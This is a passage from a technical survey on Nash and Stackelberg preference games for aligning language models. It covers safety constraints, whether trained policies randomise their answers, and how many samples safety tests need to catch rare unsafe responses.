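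Finding this policy is harder than proving that it exists. Self-play can circle around an equilibrium, and a multiplier can oscillate around the right penalty. A constrained game has both problems, and each change in the multiplier moves the equilibrium that self-play is meant to find. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses self-play without a safety constraint. It proves that the latest policy converges with high probability, without assuming a simple table of probabilities, and adds a stabilising step because the basic method may be unstable.

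There appears to be no published method for training a Nash policy under a safety limit that is proven to reach the constrained equilibrium. The field is moving quickly, so one may exist that isn't widely known. For now, a developer who wants a constraint with a guarantee has to use a scalar reward or a fixed opponent.

### Worst cases, priorities and several criteria

Some researchers change the preferences or the payoffs so that safety counts for more, without setting a limit on harm. Horwitz and colleagues do this with risk-adjusted win rates. One of their measures averages only a response's worst comparisons, such as the worst quarter. A response that always beats 60% of the opponent's responses and always loses to the rest has an ordinary win rate of 60%, but it scores zero when only the worst quarter is averaged.

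In experiments on the same safety dataset, a response won only if a language model preferred it to the opponent's and a cost model rated it safer. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, a policy trained with ordinary averages won 27.1% of the time, and the best risk-adjusted policy won 37.1%. On prompts linked to the most severe violations, they won 57.2% and 60.9% of the time, and some other risk settings did slightly worse than ordinary averaging. Each group had only 100 prompts, so the worst eighth is about a dozen prompts and these figures are very uncertain.

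The method also protects against bad comparisons, but these don't always involve harmful responses. A harmful answer that labellers consistently prefer has no bad comparisons, so its risk-adjusted win rate is high.

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds safety into the preferences. A model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved answer. After filtering out unreliable scores, the method builds pairs in which the more harmless answer is preferred, with helpfulness breaking ties. On one safety dataset, training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's harmlessness score from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14, as judged by GPT-4o.

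The priority is less strict in training than in the data. Huang and colleagues weight each pair according to the difference between the two answers' total scores. If the winner is three points more harmless and three points less helpful than the loser, the totals are equal and the pair has no effect on training. The weighting can therefore exclude some of the pairs in which safety conflicts most directly with helpfulness. Because SPA orders answers by numerical scores, its preferences contain no cycles, and a scalar reward could represent them just as well as a preference game could.

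The closest game-theoretic counterpart to a safety limit is the Blackwell winner, which Kush Bhatia and colleagues proposed in 2020, before there were preference games for language models. It is defined using a separate win rate for each criterion. A developer chooses a target, such as winning at least 45% of comparisons on safety and 40% on helpfulness. The Blackwell winner is the policy whose worst result against any opponent comes closest to that target.

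The safety part of the target is more demanding than PD-IPO's comparison with the reference policy, because the opponent can be any policy. One possible opponent always refuses, so a policy that wins 45% of safety comparisons against every opponent must be nearly as safe as a refusal on most prompts. On a dangerous prompt, refusals may be the only answers that safe, but they are unhelpful, and another possible opponent is as helpful as possible. It may therefore be impossible to meet the whole target, and the Blackwell winner is then the policy that comes closest to meeting it. A developer who needs a firm limit would have to check separately whether the policy meets the safety part.

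## Whether trained policies randomise, and what that does to testing

To check whether a policy meets a safety limit, developers sample its responses, and the number of samples they need depends on how much the responses vary. A policy trained through a preference game can vary for three reasons:

- Language models draw each token at random from a probability distribution. Reward-trained models do this too.
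- The equilibrium may give several different answers to one prompt, as in the three-answer cycle of Munos and colleagues.
- Some algorithms guarantee only that the average of many checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) approaches the equilibrium. The policy in the theorem then answers each prompt with a randomly chosen checkpoint.

### When an equilibrium mixes answers

Suppose a game has no KL penalty and no pair of answers splits people exactly in half. Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy then always gives the same answer if and only if one answer beats every other by a majority. If no such answer exists, the policy must mix, because any single answer it always gave would lose to some other answer, and an opponent that always gave that other answer would win more than half the time.

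Mixing requires a preference cycle. If every response loses to some other response, then moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it eventually leads back to an earlier response, because the list is finite. This completes a cycle. But a cycle doesn't guarantee mixing, because a response outside the cycle may beat every response in it.

A mix contains at least three answers and may leave out some of the answers in a cycle. In one example from the paper, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each by two to one. A fourth answer beats y₁ and loses to the other two by the same margin, so all four belong to a cycle. The Nash policy gives each of the first three answers a third of the time and never gives the fourth, which would win 44% of comparisons against that mix.

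Under the Luce model, where m labellers independently rank n responses, the chance that one response beats all the others shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three labellers the chance falls as 1/√n, so cutting it tenfold takes about 100 times as many responses. Like the theorem on cycles, this applies only to a limited panel. In the whole population, the response with the largest weight beats all the others, so a game based on exact population-wide preferences would give that one answer.

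Hosseini and colleagues tested games built from real lists of 64 responses, and about three quarters had a clear winner and therefore a single-answer equilibrium. Equilibria that mix several answers may be more common in the full game, which includes every response the model could write.

Errors in the preference model can also keep a policy from mixing answers. Shi and colleagues show that the policy still mixes if the model predicts every majority correctly and its two predictions for a pair, one in each order, add up to at least one. If they add up to less than one, the policy can settle on a single losing answer, as in the earlier example without antisymmetry.

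### Why the mix does not mirror public opinion

A Nash policy doesn't give each answer as often as people favour it. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, solve a game with three groups, which rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the groups' shares of the population are α₁, α₂ and α₃, all below one half, the Nash policy gives A with probability 1 − 2α₃, B with probability 1 − 2α₁ and C with probability 1 − 2α₂. With shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, the result is:

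| Answer | People who rank it first | Nash policy gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 60% |
| B | 35% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% |

More people favour B than C, but the policy gives C three times as often. Testers therefore can't use the number of people who like an answer best to predict how often a policy will give it.

Shi and colleagues study whether a different payoff could make the Nash policy match a target policy π*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the natural target gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward). If there are two possible answers and 51% of people prefer one, this target gives that answer 51% of the time, whereas the ordinary Nash policy always gives it.

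They consider every payoff that is a smooth function of the ratio between two responses' target probabilities, with the same constant whenever a response is compared with itself. Neither the function nor the constant may depend on the target policy or the number of responses. They prove that no such payoff makes the target policy the unique Nash solution in every case, so no smooth transformation of Bradley–Terry preference probabilities can either.

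The proof has an exception. If the payoff may depend on the number of responses n, the following one works:

- −π*(y′) / π*(y) when the responses y and y′ differ
- n − 1 when they are the same

This payoff is unusable in practice because the number of responses a language model can write is astronomical and unknown. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work that reaches the target by slightly modifying the RLHF objective, so reward training has the advantage on this measure of diversity.

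### What the KL penalty and temperature change

With a KL penalty, a Nash policy keeps some probability on every response the reference policy can produce, so its responses vary even when one beats all the others. Suppose A is preferred to B in 60% of comparisons, and the reference policy produces A and B equally often. A's win rate is then 10 percentage points higher than B's against any opponent. At τ = 0.1, the Nash policy produces A 73% of the time and B 27%.

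A reward-trained policy with β = 0.1 would give A 98% of the time, because a 60% majority corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. With β = 0.4, the reward-trained policy also gives A 73% of the time, so preference games aren't inherently more random. A fair comparison of the two methods should therefore match how far each policy has moved from the reference policy, not the nominal penalty weights.

After training, users and developers can also change how random a model's output is by adjusting the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution over the next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. If the policy in the table above chose its answer with its first token, it would always give A at temperature zero, and an opponent giving C would beat it 55% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the policy would give B about 2% of the time instead of 10%.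 So a safety test at a low temperature can miss answers that users will see at a higher one.

### Which model the theorem describes

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average can differ from the policy that training ends with. In its example game, b beats a with 90% of the vote, c beats b with 90%, and a beats c with 80%. The equilibrium policy chooses a and c about 36% of the time each and b about 27%. Three existing algorithms, including iterated versions of DPO and IPO, circle this mix and move away from it.

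In an extreme case, each checkpoint would nearly always give one answer, while the average over checkpoints would include all three. If answer c were unsafe, testing one checkpoint might never reveal it, and a later checkpoint might give it almost every time.

COMAL notes that deploying the average of the training checkpoints is inefficient and uncommon. A limit can also hold for the average while one checkpoint breaks it, as with PD-IPO's averaged output. If one checkpoint in 100 gives a dangerous answer 20% of the time and the others never do, the average rate is 0.2%, but a developer who releases that checkpoint gets a rate of 20%.

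A last-iterate guarantee avoids this problem. Under it, the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium, so developers can test and release the model that the theorem describes. The table compares three methods with this guarantee.

| Method | Equilibrium it approaches | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | game with a KL penalty | a table of probabilities and exact win rates |
| COMAL | game without a KL penalty | some equilibrium uses every response the initial policy can give |
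| Proximal-point self-play | game with a KL penalty | regularity conditions on the network and increasingly precise gradient estimates |

COMAL solves a game with a KL penalty, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. In theory, a round never moves the policy further from the original game's equilibrium and usually moves it closer. The penalised game can be solved quickly when the policy is a table. At τ = 0.1 and the largest permitted step size, the bound on the distance from that game's solution halves about every 70 steps.

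The main condition of COMAL's convergence theorem is demanding because it requires an equilibrium that uses every response the initial policy can give. If one answer beats all the others, the only equilibrium gives that answer every time, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that game. The four-answer example above also fails the condition.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, COMAL's win rate kept improving over 18 rounds of training, while two rival methods deteriorated sharply in the seventh. The final COMAL model beat the best version of each rival in at least 60% of comparisons. But the researchers also made COMAL's updates much more cautious after the sixth round, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reference policy. The comparisons used the same judge as training and don't show whether the final model randomised its answers as the equilibrium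 requires.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* covers more realistic policies. For these, basic self-play has a last-iterate guarantee only if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. The proximal-point version removes this restriction by keeping the policy close to both the reference policy and the policy from the end of the previous round. The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, replaces the previous round's policy with a moving average of the network's parameters, so the theorem applies to a closely related method rather than the exact one developers would run.

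### Whether language models can play a mix

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests whether language models can randomise when a situation calls for it. Foster had six models play a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the opponent wins by mismatching. Foster raised the matching player's prize for one of the matching outcomes, which should not change that player's equilibrium strategy of choosing each action half the time.

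The models instead based their choices on the prize. When the prize was largest, they chose the corresponding action in 95% to 99.7% of replies if they reasoned first. In many replies, they worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action.

In all 1,440 replies where the two actions had equal prizes, Gemma 4 picked whichever was listed first. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the model picked each one exactly half the time. A tester who looked only at this overall split would think the model was randomising, although its reply to any given prompt was completely predictable.

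The models also failed at the simpler task of choosing between two letters with stated probabilities. With reasoning, both Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal. Access to a random number generator cut the six models' average errors from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

Foster gives models the rules of a game in a prompt and doesn't test the effects of Nash training. Nash training adjusts the probabilities of responses directly, so the model doesn't have to identify the situation as a game. The results therefore don't show that a Nash-trained model would fail to randomise. They suggest checking models that reason before they answer, because reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error in following the stated probabilities from 9.1 to 18.4 points.

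### How many samples a test needs

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent response, the chance of seeing it at least once in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, a tester needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

| Rate of the behaviour | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
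| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

If a tester samples 1,000 responses and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

These figures suggest that mixing is less of a problem for testers than it sounds. If an equilibrium gives an unsafe answer 30% of the time, a single sample will probably miss it, but nine samples have a 95% chance of revealing it and take little compute. Rare unsafe answers take many more samples to find, but any model that samples its tokens can produce those.

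A preference game with a KL penalty can still leave rare answers more common than an unbounded reward would, because its bounded payoffs limit how far training can suppress them. In the earlier example, where the Nash policy gave an unsafe response about once in 1,300 attempts, testers would need about 3,900 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. An equilibrium that spreads probability over thousands of answers could also include a harmful one that appears very rarely.

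Testers must also decide how to divide samples between prompts. Suppose a test has 876 prompts. If every prompt has a 0.1% failure rate, sampling one response to each gives a 58% chance of seeing at least one failure, and it makes no difference whether further samples come from new prompts or old ones. If instead a single prompt fails half the time and the rest never do, sampling once per prompt has a 50% chance of finding the failure, and sampling ten times per prompt raises that to 99.9%. Applying the 2,995-sample standard to every prompt separately would take 2.6 million responses.

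Developers who can read the model's token probabilities can estimate risk with less computation. They can calculate the exact probability of a specific harmful response without waiting for the model to produce it. This gives only a lower limit on the risk, because the same harmful content can be worded in many ways. They can also sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few responses have very large weights, which is especially likely with long texts. Both techniques work on a Nash policy as well as on a reward-trained one.

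### How much safety results vary in practice

Safety results vary considerably even for ordinary instruction-tuned models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four of them, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful prompts. The study ran each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (four temperatures, five seeds) and labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label differed across these combinations for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model.

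For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the multi-sample result 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 1, a test with one response to each of the 876 prompts would mislabel about 85 of them. The study recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at high ones, and ten when combining results from different temperatures.

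Ten samples may be enough to find a model's most common response to a prompt, but safety can depend on rare ones. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one response that isn't a refusal. Testers should therefore report how often the model fails on each prompt, as well as the most common label for its responses.

The main comparisons between Nash-trained and reward-trained models don't show whether Nash training makes this variation worse. Pásztor and colleagues compare a Nash-MD model with a reward-trained one, and the COMAL experiments include DPO, but the win rates and benchmark scores they report don't measure this variation. A direct test would train both kinds of model from the same base and preferences, match their distance from the reference policy, and sample each many times on the same harmful prompts. It would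 need about 23,500 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%.

### The case for keeping several answers

Randomising also has benefits. If people disagree about a question of taste or values, a policy that always gives the same answer never satisfies those who wanted a different one. If that answer contains an unnoticed mistake, every user who asks the question receives it. A policy that randomises exposes only some users to each mistake, although it may make more kinds of mistake.

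Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, argue that Nash training often preserves too little diversity. They study a system that writes k responses and lets the user choose. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the Nash policy always writes A, so all k responses are the same and the other 49% never see B. They prove that, in some cases like this, the guaranteed win rate never rises more than slightly above one half, however many responses the system writes. This agrees with the theorem of Liu and colleagues, because the policy collapses to a single response when that response beats all the others.

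Their alternative is a game with k + 1 players, in which a player wins if the user prefers its response to all k responses from the others. When everyone uses the same policy, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no other policy can do better than that. So k samples from the equilibrium policy must satisfy the user at least as well as any single rival response with probability

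k / (k + 1)

This is 67% for two samples and 90% for nine, and Cai and Zheng prove that no method can guarantee more in general. In the 51–49 example with k = 2, the equilibrium policy outputs A 50.5% of the time and B 49.5%. Two samples then include a response the user likes at least as much as any fixed rival 87.5% of the time, compared with 51% for the ordinary Nash policy.

This form of diversity creates a safety risk. To meet the guarantee, the system must sometimes write any response that more than 1/(k + 1) of users like best. With nine samples (k = 9), that includes any response that more than 10% of users like best, even if it is harmful. Developers would need a separate safety limit, and testers would have to check all nine responses because the user can pick the worst one.

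### A more predictable game

Pásztor and colleagues consider the randomness of Nash policies undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. They propose a Stackelberg game instead, in which a leader writes a response, and a follower reads it and tries to write one that people prefer. The leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower sees its actual response before replying. Without a KL penalty, there is always a solution in which both players are deterministic.

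In the example with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the follower responds to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader then wins 45% of comparisons with A, 35% with B and 20% with C, so it always chooses A. This makes the leader predictable, but its guaranteed win rate is 45%, compared with 50% for the Nash policy. If the three groups are equal, the leader has no reason to prefer any answer, and the guarantee falls to 33%.

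In practice, a trained leader is less predictable, because the KL penalty that makes the solution unique also keeps some probability on every response the reference policy can write. The training algorithm's guarantee also covers only the average of the policies it produces, and Pásztor and colleagues leave a guarantee for the final policy to later work.

Each method was used to train a 500-million-parameter Qwen model. The leader's responses were about as good as those of the model trained with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The follower's revisions beat the Nash-MD model 59.4% of the time and a reward-trained model 65.6% of the time, but required generating a second response.

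A system that uses the follower needs safety tests of its revisions as well as its first drafts, because people may prefer a revision that is worse in ways they didn't judge. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, revising raised the length-corrected win rate on a general chat benchmark from 35.0% to 44.6%, but lowered the score on a benchmark that checks whether responses follow exact instructions from 71.7% to 61.9%.
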